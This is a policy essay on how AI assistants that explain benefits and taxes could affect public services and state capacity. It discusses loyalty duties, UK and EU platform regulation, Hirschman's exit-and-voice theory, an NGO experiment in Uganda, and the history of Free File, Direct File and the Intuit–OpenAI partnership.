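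They also call agent advocates "a pareto improvement" on platform agents, meaning that some people would gain and nobody would lose. But public offices could lose, because a perfectly loyal agent would appeal against its user's council tax band whenever that might save money, however many appeals the valuation office already had. Lawyers face a similar conflict, which is why English solicitors owe duties to the court as well as to their clients. An agent that deals with the state would need a comparable duty, at least to avoid misleading officials or sending them duplicates.

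A citizen may also not want to delegate some things, even to a loyal agent. An agent that fills in a form saves her an evening without taking away anything she values. If it spoke for her at a meeting about a new housing estate, it could report the opinion she already held, but she would miss the chance to hear her neighbours and change her mind.

### A legal duty of loyalty

*New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy* (2024), an essay from the American think tank FAI, poses the question "Whom Does It Serve?" about AI agents. The law could address this question by imposing a duty of loyalty. In English law, trustees, solicitors and others who owe such a duty must not put themselves in a position where their own interests conflict with those of the people they serve, or make a secret profit from their role.

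An assistant company with this duty couldn't take money to send a claimant to a paid form-filling service when the official form was free, unless she knew about the payment and agreed to it. If it did, a court could make the company hand over its profit even if she couldn't prove a loss. That would help people whose losses are too small to justify individual lawsuits, provided someone brought a case for all of them. But the duty wouldn't cover honest mistakes, so the grandmother who lost £895 because an assistant misread a rule would have no claim for disloyalty.

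English courts seem unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty on assistant companies themselves. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that car dealers who arranged customers' loans and took commission from the lenders did not owe those customers a duty of loyalty. The dealers were pursuing their own commercial interests, and the customers could not reasonably have expected otherwise. An assistant company could make the same argument, although a product sold as a personal assistant invites more trust than a car dealer does. In the United States, a 2022 federal privacy bill included a section headed "duty of loyalty", but Congress never passed it.

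Breaches would be hard to detect. Suppose an assistant recommends a certain firm in 10% of its answers about tax returns, and a secret deal raises this to 13%. A tester would need about 1,800 answers from before the deal and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. Even then, the company could attribute the difference to a new version of the model. A regulator would therefore need access to the company's contracts, instructions and training data, as well as the power to test the product.

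In 2019, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a deeper objection to proposals for such duties on social media companies. They argued that a company that makes its money from advertising can't be loyal to its users while its directors also owe duties to shareholders. They also argued that the label might make the company look more trustworthy than it is and distract from more drastic remedies, such as breaking it up. This conflict is less of a problem for an assistant funded by subscriptions, but people who can't pay would then have weaker protection.

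### The UK's rules for Google

In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to impose special rules on the company. More than 90% of British searches take place on Google. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. According to the law firm Macfarlanes in *Key takeaways from the CMA's first round of SMS designations*, the CMA reasoned that Gemini is a "user" of the search engine because Google's search results are only one of many inputs to its answers. The CMA also found that few people used Gemini like a search engine, and it is keeping the exclusion under review.

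From 17 December 2026, the CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* will bar Google from considering whether a publisher advertises or has another commercial deal with it when ranking unpaid results, including those within AI answers. Google must also judge its own services by the same criteria as other companies'. This fair ranking rule will cover a question about Guardian's Allowance asked in AI Mode, but not the same question asked in the Gemini app.

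The rule defines a publisher as anyone who puts content on the web, so HMRC and Citizens Advice qualify. They will get at least 30 business days' notice of ranking changes that they could adapt to. But the rule doesn't require Google to put the official source first, and it exempts paid results. If a change harms publishers, Google has to pass their feedback to the CMA only when at least 50 of them respond within 30 business days. If a change buried one department's page about one benefit, 50 publishers would probably never respond.

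Another rule, imposed in June 2026, lets publishers keep their content out of Google's AI features and requires clear links to the sources of AI answers. The CMA announced that Google has nine months to comply. Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes* describes the rule as the first of its kind under the new regime. A department would gain little by opting out, because Google's AI summary would then rely on someone else's account of the department's rules. It may gain more from another part of the rule, which gives publishers figures on how users engage with their content in AI features (CMA, *Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). Departments can't currently get these figures from their own visitor statistics.

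The early proposals did less about defaults. KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, told the CMA that the proposals "would do little to open up distribution channels" to rival search services. In September the CMA (2026) proposed that people choose a search service when they first use an Android phone or the Chrome browser, with a yearly reminder, and that the options include AI assistants. Google is contesting the plan and OpenAI supports wider eligibility, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026). The search company DuckDuckGo worries that the method for allocating places could favour large AI apps. According to Wraight's *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (2026), the CMA had not decided by 5 November but expected to by the end of the year.

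### The EU's rules for ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The risks include harm to elections and public debate, which could cover systematic errors about how to vote. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI has until the end of December to comply and must also be more open about its ads.

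Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that the designation covers only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information. If ChatGPT misstates a benefit rule when it answers without searching, the strictest duties may not apply, though the user can hardly tell whether it searched. Stan also notes that classing ChatGPT as a platform could have shielded OpenAI from liability for ChatGPT's answers. The Act provides a way to question OpenAI about ChatGPT's search function, but it isn't a scheme for compensating people.

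The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover. By early 2026, the Commission had not designated any. It had designated Google Search, and it was investigating whether Google favoured its own services there. In January 2026, it began to specify how Google must share search data with competitors and open Android features to rival AI services. These measures could help a small assistant compete with Gemini, but the Act doesn't give citizens a right to an accurate or impartial answer.

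### How far competition limits this power

ChatGPT is good evidence that a dominant intermediary can face a serious challenger. It launched in late 2022, and its search function now has 159.1 million users in the EU. Anyone who dislikes its ads can try Claude or another assistant within a minute. Companies can also compete on accuracy, which varied widely between products on voting questions in the test before the American midterms.

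Competition does less to correct faults that users can't see, such as a missing source. Switching also becomes harder as an assistant learns more about its user. ChatGPT can draw on past conversations and Gemini on a person's search history, and a new assistant would start without either. The CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026) now requires Google to provide free tools for moving search data to another company when a user authorises it, but it doesn't cover what people have told ChatGPT.

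Open models may limit the companies' power more here than in other fields. Building a rival to Google for shopping or news requires an index of much of the web. An assistant for British public services needs far less, since the Government Digital Service runs GOV.UK Chat on about 100,000 pages. A charity could run an open-weight model on the same pages without showing ads or keeping the conversations. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the companies behind the best open models can restrict them by licence or stop releasing new ones, but this kind of assistant may not need the newest model. It would be harder for the charity to get people to use its assistant when their phones already have another one built in.

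## Private provision beside the state, and what it does to state capacity

A company or charity that runs an assistant to explain benefit rules is doing a job that the state also does. Private clinics, schools and hauliers have worked beside public ones for much longer. Some social scientists think such parallel provision weakens state capacity, the ability of public bodies to carry out law and policy.

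In their argument, people with money, time or confidence leave the public service for a private one and stop complaining about the public one, so managers and politicians hear less about its faults. Voters who don't use the public service see less reason to pay for it. Staff and money go elsewhere, the service gets worse, and more people have a reason to leave. Any of these steps can fail to follow from the one before, and most studies test only one step.

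### Nigeria's railways

Albert Hirschman got the idea for his theory of exit and voice from the Nigerian state railway. By voice he meant any attempt to change a bad situation instead of escaping from it (quoted in Helper). In the 1960s, lorries were taking long-distance freight such as groundnuts from the railway. Hirschman thought this competition weakened the pressure on the railway to improve, because the customers who cared most about delays, and would have fought hardest for a better service, switched to lorries. Managers could do without their business because the government covered the losses.

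A small loss of users can end most of the complaints about a service. Suppose 1,000 people use a bad service and 100 of them would complain. If 200 people leave, including 80 of those who would complain, the service loses a fifth of its users but four fifths of its potential complainers.

BusinessDay reports that freight on Nigeria's railway fell from three million tons in 1960 to 15,000 in 2005, and passengers from three million a year to 500,000. It blames erratic service and a lack of commitment from successive governments. Customers may have left because the railway was failing, and it might have failed even if they had stayed to complain.

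Hirschman's argument also depends on particular conditions. If a school loses funding with every pupil who leaves, its head teacher notices at once. And some people who use a private supplier never had a public service to leave. *Silence and Voice in Nigeria’s Hybrid Urban Water Markets* applies his framework to households in Lagos and Benin City, where water sellers compete with a state utility whose pipes reach only part of the population. Families there who buy from a tanker because they have no pipe haven't chosen exit over voice.

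### Credit for help that people don't see

People may also stop supporting a public service because they don't realise they use it. *Who Says They Have Ever Used A Government Social Program?* (Mettler and Koch, 2012) analysed a survey that asked Americans whether they had ever used a government social programme. Fifty-seven per cent said no, but later in the survey 96 per cent of those people reported using at least one of 21 specific programmes.

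In *Invisibility and Policy Design*, Mettler argues that the design of the programmes explains this, not the ignorance of the people who use them. A programme affects how people think about government only if they notice the benefit and can trace it to the government. Food stamps meet both conditions. A tax deduction for mortgage interest may be worth more, but to the homeowner it looks like a smaller tax bill. Mettler calls programmes that work through the tax system or private organisations the "submerged state".

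Figures published by Good Authority show this pattern. Among people who had used the mortgage deduction, 60% said they had never used a government social programme, compared with 44% of those who had received a Social Security pension or survivor's benefit and 25% of those who had received food stamps. Visibility can't fully explain the pattern, since nobody gets food stamps without dealing with the government. Mettler and Koch suspected that some people take "government social program" to mean welfare for the undeserving, and don't apply the term to themselves.

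Their analysis still found that using direct programmes made people more aware of the government's role, while using submerged ones did not. This matters for accountability because voters can't reward or punish politicians for something they haven't noticed. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Americans Can't See Government*, most Americans didn't notice the benefits that the Obama administration extended to the middle class in 2009 and 2010, because most of them came through hidden programmes. The same summary reports that even a little information can help people judge which programmes they want. If so, this lack of awareness is unusually easy to fix.

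### An experiment in Uganda

The best test of whether an outside provider can weaken a public service comes from rural Uganda. *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020) studies a large foreign non-governmental organisation (NGO) that offered basic health care. In 2010 the NGO entered 66 villages chosen at random from a group of 127. Because the choice was random, later differences between these villages and the rest are good evidence of the NGO's effect.

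The year before, the government had tried to recruit a health worker for every village, and had one in place in 73. The government's workers were unpaid volunteers who visited pregnant women and young children at home. The NGO's workers made similar visits but also earned about $19 a month by selling products such as soap.

By the end of 2012, the NGO had hired the government's worker in about half of the villages that had one. The economists therefore looked separately at three situations.

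| Before the NGO arrived | Whom the NGO hired | Change in share of households getting care from any health worker | Change in infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government worker | A local person | +33 points | −84 |
| Government worker present | The government worker | −24 points | +64 |
| Government worker present | Someone else | +7 points (statistically uncertain) | −39 |

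Care got worse in the villages where the government's worker moved to the NGO, even though the same person was still there. This may be because the NGO's workers earned their income from sales, which left less time for health work. In other surveys, they spent three to five hours a week on it, compared with about ten for government volunteers in similar areas.

Where there had been no government worker, the NGO saved lives, but the chance that the village school had opened at all in the previous week fell by about five percentage points, from 89%. Deserranno and colleagues suspect that the NGO hired teachers part-time, since they were the other skilled people in the village, but had no data on teachers to confirm it.

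The two rows for villages with a government worker are weaker evidence than the rest. The villages the NGO entered were chosen at random, but the people it hired there were not, and each row covers fewer than about 20 villages. The random comparison shows that across all the villages with a government worker, the NGO's arrival reduced the share of households getting any care by 14 percentage points. The published version, *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (2025), emphasizes that the NGO tended to replace the government's worker where skilled people were scarce and to add a second worker where they weren't.

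The government service in these villages shrank because the NGO hired its staff, so the experiment is strong evidence for the link about staff. It provides no evidence for Hirschman's links about exit and voice, because nobody stopped complaining or withdrew political support.

### When outside providers did no harm

Other research finds no damage to the state, or even a benefit. In a 2016 book on NGOs in Kenya, the political scientist Jennifer Brass found that officials and NGOs often planned and delivered services together, and that officials had adopted some of the NGOs' more open ways of working. In a 2012 paper based on opinion surveys from several African countries, Audrey Sacks of the World Bank found that where donors and other outside groups provided services, people tended to be more willing to accept their government's authority, for example to collect taxes. Sacks's finding is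 only a correlation, and governments that work well may attract more donors.

In an experiment in India, published in 2015, Simone Dietrich and Matthew Winters told some people that the United States had paid for a health programme there. Learning this did not noticeably lower people's opinion of their own government.

These results are compatible with the Ugandan ones, partly because Sacks, Dietrich and Winters asked what people thought of the state, while the Ugandan study counted health visits and deaths. A mother could credit her government with bringing in the NGO even though the NGO had hired away the government's health worker.

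The effect also depends on the supply of skilled people. An organisation adds to what the public gets if it brings its own staff or finds people the state couldn't recruit, but not if it hires the only trained person in the village. Coordination can prevent some of this harm, and Brass saw a good deal of coordination in Kenya. Uganda had no national record of where the government's health workers were, so the NGO could not have planned around them.

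### The American promise not to compete

Online tax filing in the United States is the closest precedent for AI assistants, because private software stands between citizens and a public office. In 2002 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, signed an agreement with the Free File Alliance, a group of software companies. The companies promised free software for at least 60% of taxpayers, a share they later raised to 70%. In return, the IRS promised not to offer its own free online filing software.

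Only 2.8% of eligible people used the free versions for the 2024 tax year, according to *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general that audits the IRS. An earlier TIGTA survey found that many eligible people who paid didn't know about Free File or how to reach it. Some companies had also hidden their Free File pages from search engines. More than 14 million people who qualified may have paid one of the participating companies anyway, according to Nextgov/FCW's *IRS returns to relying on tax prep companies for free filing* (2025).

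The news organisation ProPublica revealed in 2019 that Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, was among the companies that hid their pages. At the end of that year, the IRS and the companies changed their agreement to ban the practice and drop the IRS's promise not to compete. In 2022 Intuit agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $141 million to settle claims by all 50 states that it had steered people who could file free into paying. The money went to about 4.4 million people, who got about $32 each. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Intuit to stop advertising products as free when most people couldn't get them free, and Intuit challenged the order in court.

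This history doesn't fit the chain very well. The IRS had promised not to build a public filing website, so American taxpayers had no good one to abandon for TurboTax. The companies protected their position through a contract and lobbying, and they spent more than $39 million on lobbying between 2006 and 2023, according to Money Digest's *The Easy Tax Filing System The IRS Is Getting Rid Of*. A private provider can therefore hold back a state's capacity even if it takes no users or staff from the state.

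### Direct File

The IRS opened its own free service, Direct File, in 12 states in 2024 and extended it to 25 states in 2025. The number of accepted returns rose from 140,803 to 296,531. Most of this increase came from wider eligibility, though supporters described it as fast growth. *Direct File usage and cost levels*, a chapter by the Economic Security Project, which campaigned for the service, puts the number of eligible households at 15.4 million in the first year and 32.2 million in the second, according to a revised estimate. About 0.9% of them filed successfully in each year. Free File's rate was three times as high, though it had been running for more than 20 years.

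Several things limited the use of Direct File. It accepted only certain kinds of income, and 59% of the 751,000 people who signed in during 2025 did not file through it, some because they turned out to be ineligible. Its managers also blamed news reports in February 2025 that the service had already closed, and a lack of publicity. In mid-March, with a month of the tax season left, the team was told to stop development.

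Route Fifty's *Direct File is 'beloved by its users,' internal IRS report says* (2025) reports that 94% of those surveyed rated Direct File excellent or above average, but TIGTA notes that managers didn't survey the people who gave up partway. A better sign of progress is that the IRS rejected 12% of the returns sent through Direct File in its second year, down from 27% in its first.

The Treasury Department's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025) led to the program's suspension that October, on grounds of low use and high cost. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that "it wasn't used very much" and that the private sector could do better, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald.

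The cost per return depends on which costs one includes. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *A Better Way Forward on Tax Filing*, which opposed Direct File, divides at least $41 million by the number of accepted returns and gets about $138. TIGTA counted $16.2 million for the financial year through May, or about $55 a return, but left out much of the support from other parts of the IRS. Either figure would have been lower if more people had filed, because writing tax software takes mostly the same work for one user as for a million. If ten times as many people had filed at a total cost of $41 million, each return would have cost under $14. Some costs rise with use, however, such as the $3.64 the IRS paid for each new user's identity check.

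The foundation also objects that Direct File created a conflict of interest. The agency that helps someone fill in a return also checks it and collects the tax, so it might be less eager than a private adviser to find a deduction. The objection is reasonable, but it is a good argument for letting people choose between a public service and a private one, not for leaving them without the public one.

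Demand for Direct File is hard to judge from two filing seasons. In December 2024, almost three quarters of American taxpayers under retirement age expressed interest in using it, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Congress Could Improve Tax Filing*, but expressing interest takes much less effort than changing how one files. The IRS's own survey asked people whether they would still want a public service if it cost the government at least $10 to $20 per return (Bloomberg Government's *Filing Taxes Free at IRS Will Change Again, Explained*). The Economic Security Project points out that the Treasury left the results out of its report because of the survey's "unscientific methodology". It adds that officials treated low use as a reason to close Direct File but as a reason to improve Free File.

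Direct File's most useful warning for other public services is that a government can launch a service late, restrict who may use it, barely advertise it and then close it because few people used it. Direct File might have failed even with more time and publicity, but the government closed it before anyone could find out. The IRS built the service in about a year once it was free to try, so two decades of private provision had not destroyed its capacity.

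A year after the suspension, Intuit began offering free federal filing to everyone, however complicated their taxes, with a flat $15 fee for state returns. Bramwell (2026), in *Intuit Offers Free Federal Tax Filing with Credit Karma Tax*, describes it as a relaunch. Credit Karma already had a tax service of that name before Intuit bought the company in 2020, but competition officials made Intuit sell that service to another company. The new offer is better than what many taxpayers had before, and it weakens the claim that private companies will always charge once the state has gone. But Credit Karma earns much of its money by matching people with loans and credit cards. American law requires a company to get consent before using a tax return for this, and many people agree to such requests without reading them. Intuit can also withdraw the offer at any time.

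### TurboTax inside ChatGPT

In November 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a partnership worth more than $100 million that would bring Intuit's products into ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI inks $100 million deal with Intuit* (2025) reports that Intuit is paying OpenAI. The money is for AI services that Intuit uses in its own products. Neither source describes it as a payment for recommending TurboTax.

People who connect TurboTax to ChatGPT can estimate their refund, see which TurboTax products suit them and reach a tax expert, according to a TurboTax help page. Intuit describes the handover to an expert as "converting questions into expert-led actions in TurboTax". It offers similar tools in Claude through a partnership with Anthropic (Intuit).

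This arrangement could be harmless, since someone who connects TurboTax presumably wants to use it, and an accurate estimate is useful. The risk is to people who only ask how to file their taxes. OpenAI has a large customer that would prefer them to hear about TurboTax, but none with a similar interest in Free File or the free help that volunteers give at libraries and community centres. The deal is evidence of a motive to leave out the free options, but repeated tests are needed to show whether ChatGPT does so.

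### Which links hold for assistants

The first link looks different with an assistant. A groundnut exporter who switched to lorries no longer needed the railway. Someone who asks ChatGPT about Guardian's Allowance instead of using the official website still needs HMRC to pay it, so she will still care if HMRC loses her form or takes six months to decide. This is a strong reason to expect less damage than in Hirschman's example.

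The next link, a fall in complaints, seems to be the opposite of what is happening. Complaints to ombudsmen have been rising, and AI makes them easier to write. But an assistant can help someone appeal against a decision while removing her reason to complain that the official guidance is confusing or that nobody answers the phone. Complaints about decisions could rise while complaints about guidance and helplines fall. Departments could check this by publishing figures for the two separately, along with feedback left on their web pages. This would not replace the search data they lose when people ask an assistant instead.

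Mettler's research suggests that the state could also lose credit for the help it provides. An assistant might answer a question about the allowance using text that civil servants wrote and taxpayers paid for, and the user may well thank the assistant. HMRC's name on her bank statement shows her where the money came from, but nothing similar identifies the source of the advice. An assistant could reduce the problem by naming the department in its answer, not only in a link that few people open. The effect on credit is a plausible guess until someone tests it, for example by showing some users an answer with the department's name and others the same answer without it, then asking both groups who had helped them.

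The state is less likely to lose staff to AI assistants than it was to lose them to private providers in Uganda, because running ChatGPT doesn't require hiring nurses or benefit advisers away from the state. AI companies compete with governments for engineers and can usually pay them more, but a department that loses an engineer can recruit from a much larger pool than a Ugandan village has.

Money is an important link between private provision and state capacity. Small helplines cost more per call than large ones because they need proportionally more spare staff to keep waits short when calls arrive in bunches. Suppose a helpline gets 100 calls an hour, each lasting six minutes, and aims to answer 80% of them within 20 seconds. By the standard formula for call queues, it needs 14 advisers. If AI assistants take over the easy questions, leaving 40 harder calls an hour that last nine minutes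 each, it needs 9.

14 advisers ÷ 100 calls = 0.14 advisers per hourly call

9 advisers ÷ 40 calls = 0.225 advisers per hourly call

Calls have fallen by 60%, but the number of staff needed has fallen by only 36%, and each call costs about 61% more. The helpline is doing harder work to the same standard, but to a finance ministry it looks like a declining service with rising costs per call. Officials made much the same case against Direct File. The people still calling would include many whom an assistant had failed to help, and others who can't or won't use one.

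The last link is limited in a way it wasn't for the railway. Lorries could run however bad the trains were, but an assistant's answers on benefits get worse if the official pages do. AI companies therefore have some interest in the state explaining itself well. But they don't pay for the pages, and they don't lose much when one is wrong; the outdated £13 charity fee, for example, cost Google nothing.

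Taken together, the links suggest that AI assistants could plausibly leave departments knowing less about what people need and make it harder for them to justify their phone lines and counters. A general collapse of public services looks unlikely. So far, this assessment rests on reasoning from other cases. No study has followed a department's budget or staffing and traced a cut to people's use of assistants.

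### Whether AI erodes institutions

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the American law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make the much broader claim that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions", by which they mean the rule of law, universities and a free press. They argue that institutions survive by adapting, which they do through people who work together, question each other and take responsibility. AI, they argue, wears away expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people.

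The interview *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) attributes the harm to the design of AI systems, not to bad actors or faulty products. The same interviewees distinguish institutions from organisations in *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026). A benefits office could keep its building, budget and staff while the institution around it weakened, for example because officials no longer understood the rules well enough to notice when software had applied them wrongly.

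Public service advisers who answer routine questions learn how the rules affect people, and they use that knowledge on hard cases. If AI assistants answer all the routine questions, new advisers will have fewer chances to learn this. Citizens who never speak to an official also have less chance to convince one that a rule makes no sense.

But the same argument would apply to letters, telephones and websites. They also reduced contact between citizens and officials, and public institutions adapted to them. The Jotwell review, which discusses the paper alongside a response by the legal scholar Andrew Perlman, notes that trust in institutions had been falling for years. AI can't have started that decline, although it could speed it up.

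The claim that AI has these effects "at every turn" is also hard to reconcile with the evidence. People without lawyers have used assistants to bring cases to court, which gives them more contact with the rule of law than they had before. This has strained judges, but a court that hears more people isn't simply being destroyed. The effects also depend greatly on how a public body uses the technology. GOV.UK Chat answers from pages that named departments maintain, and Direct File's chatbot worked alongside staff. Hartzog and Silbey describe dangers that a government should plan for, but they don't show that these dangers are unavoidable.

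### Keeping a direct channel

One safeguard is to guarantee that people can deal with a public body directly, both online and through a member of staff. Someone misled by an assistant could then check with the public body itself. The body would also keep hearing from the public, and it would have an alternative if an AI company raised its prices or changed its terms.

Direct File suggests how staff and software can support each other. In 2025 the IRS received 47,499 requests for live chat with staff, who answered 96% of them within two minutes. It also introduced a chatbot for questions about eligibility. TIGTA reports that the chatbot resolved 68% of more than 16,000 conversations without a live chat, which left about 5,000 for staff. The true success rate may be lower, since users who gave up would also have avoided a live chat. But the design was sound, because users could reach a person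 when the software wasn't enough.

Some countries already guarantee by law that people can use public services without going online. Spanish law lets individuals choose whether to deal with public bodies electronically. In 2022 France's highest administrative court ruled that the government could make foreigners apply online for residence permits only if it offered another route to those who couldn't. A 2024 law in the Brussels region requires public services to keep offline options such as a counter or a phone line.

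A legal right to deal with the state directly doesn't guarantee much by itself. Many Spanish public offices began to see only people with appointments, which were often easiest to book online, and the national ombudsman criticised them for it. Americans could post a paper tax return to the IRS throughout the Free File years, but they had no direct way to file that was as convenient as TurboTax.

A useful guarantee would therefore set a standard of service, such as how long callers wait and whether the adviser can see their records. It would also stop the government from cutting the budget in proportion to the fall in users. In the helpline example, cutting staff by 60% because calls had fallen by 60% would leave five or six advisers where nine were needed. Calls would arrive as fast as six advisers could answer them, so the queue would keep growing.

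In-person service costs money that could go to benefits or hospitals, and no department should keep a counter open for three visitors a week. A department could share premises with others, or send staff to libraries on fixed days. It could also judge the service by what would happen to its remaining users if it closed, rather than by how its cost per visit compares with a website's. Even if a website costs a tenth as much, it can't replace the counter for a parent who can't read the letter that stopped her benefit.

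The online part of the guarantee needs protection from contracts as well as from budget cuts. A government that buys or promotes private assistants could keep the right to build its own service by refusing any clause like the one the IRS accepted in 2002. It would also have to tell people that the service exists. Direct File was open to 32 million households in the year it was most widely available, but its managers thought many of them had heard only that it was gone.
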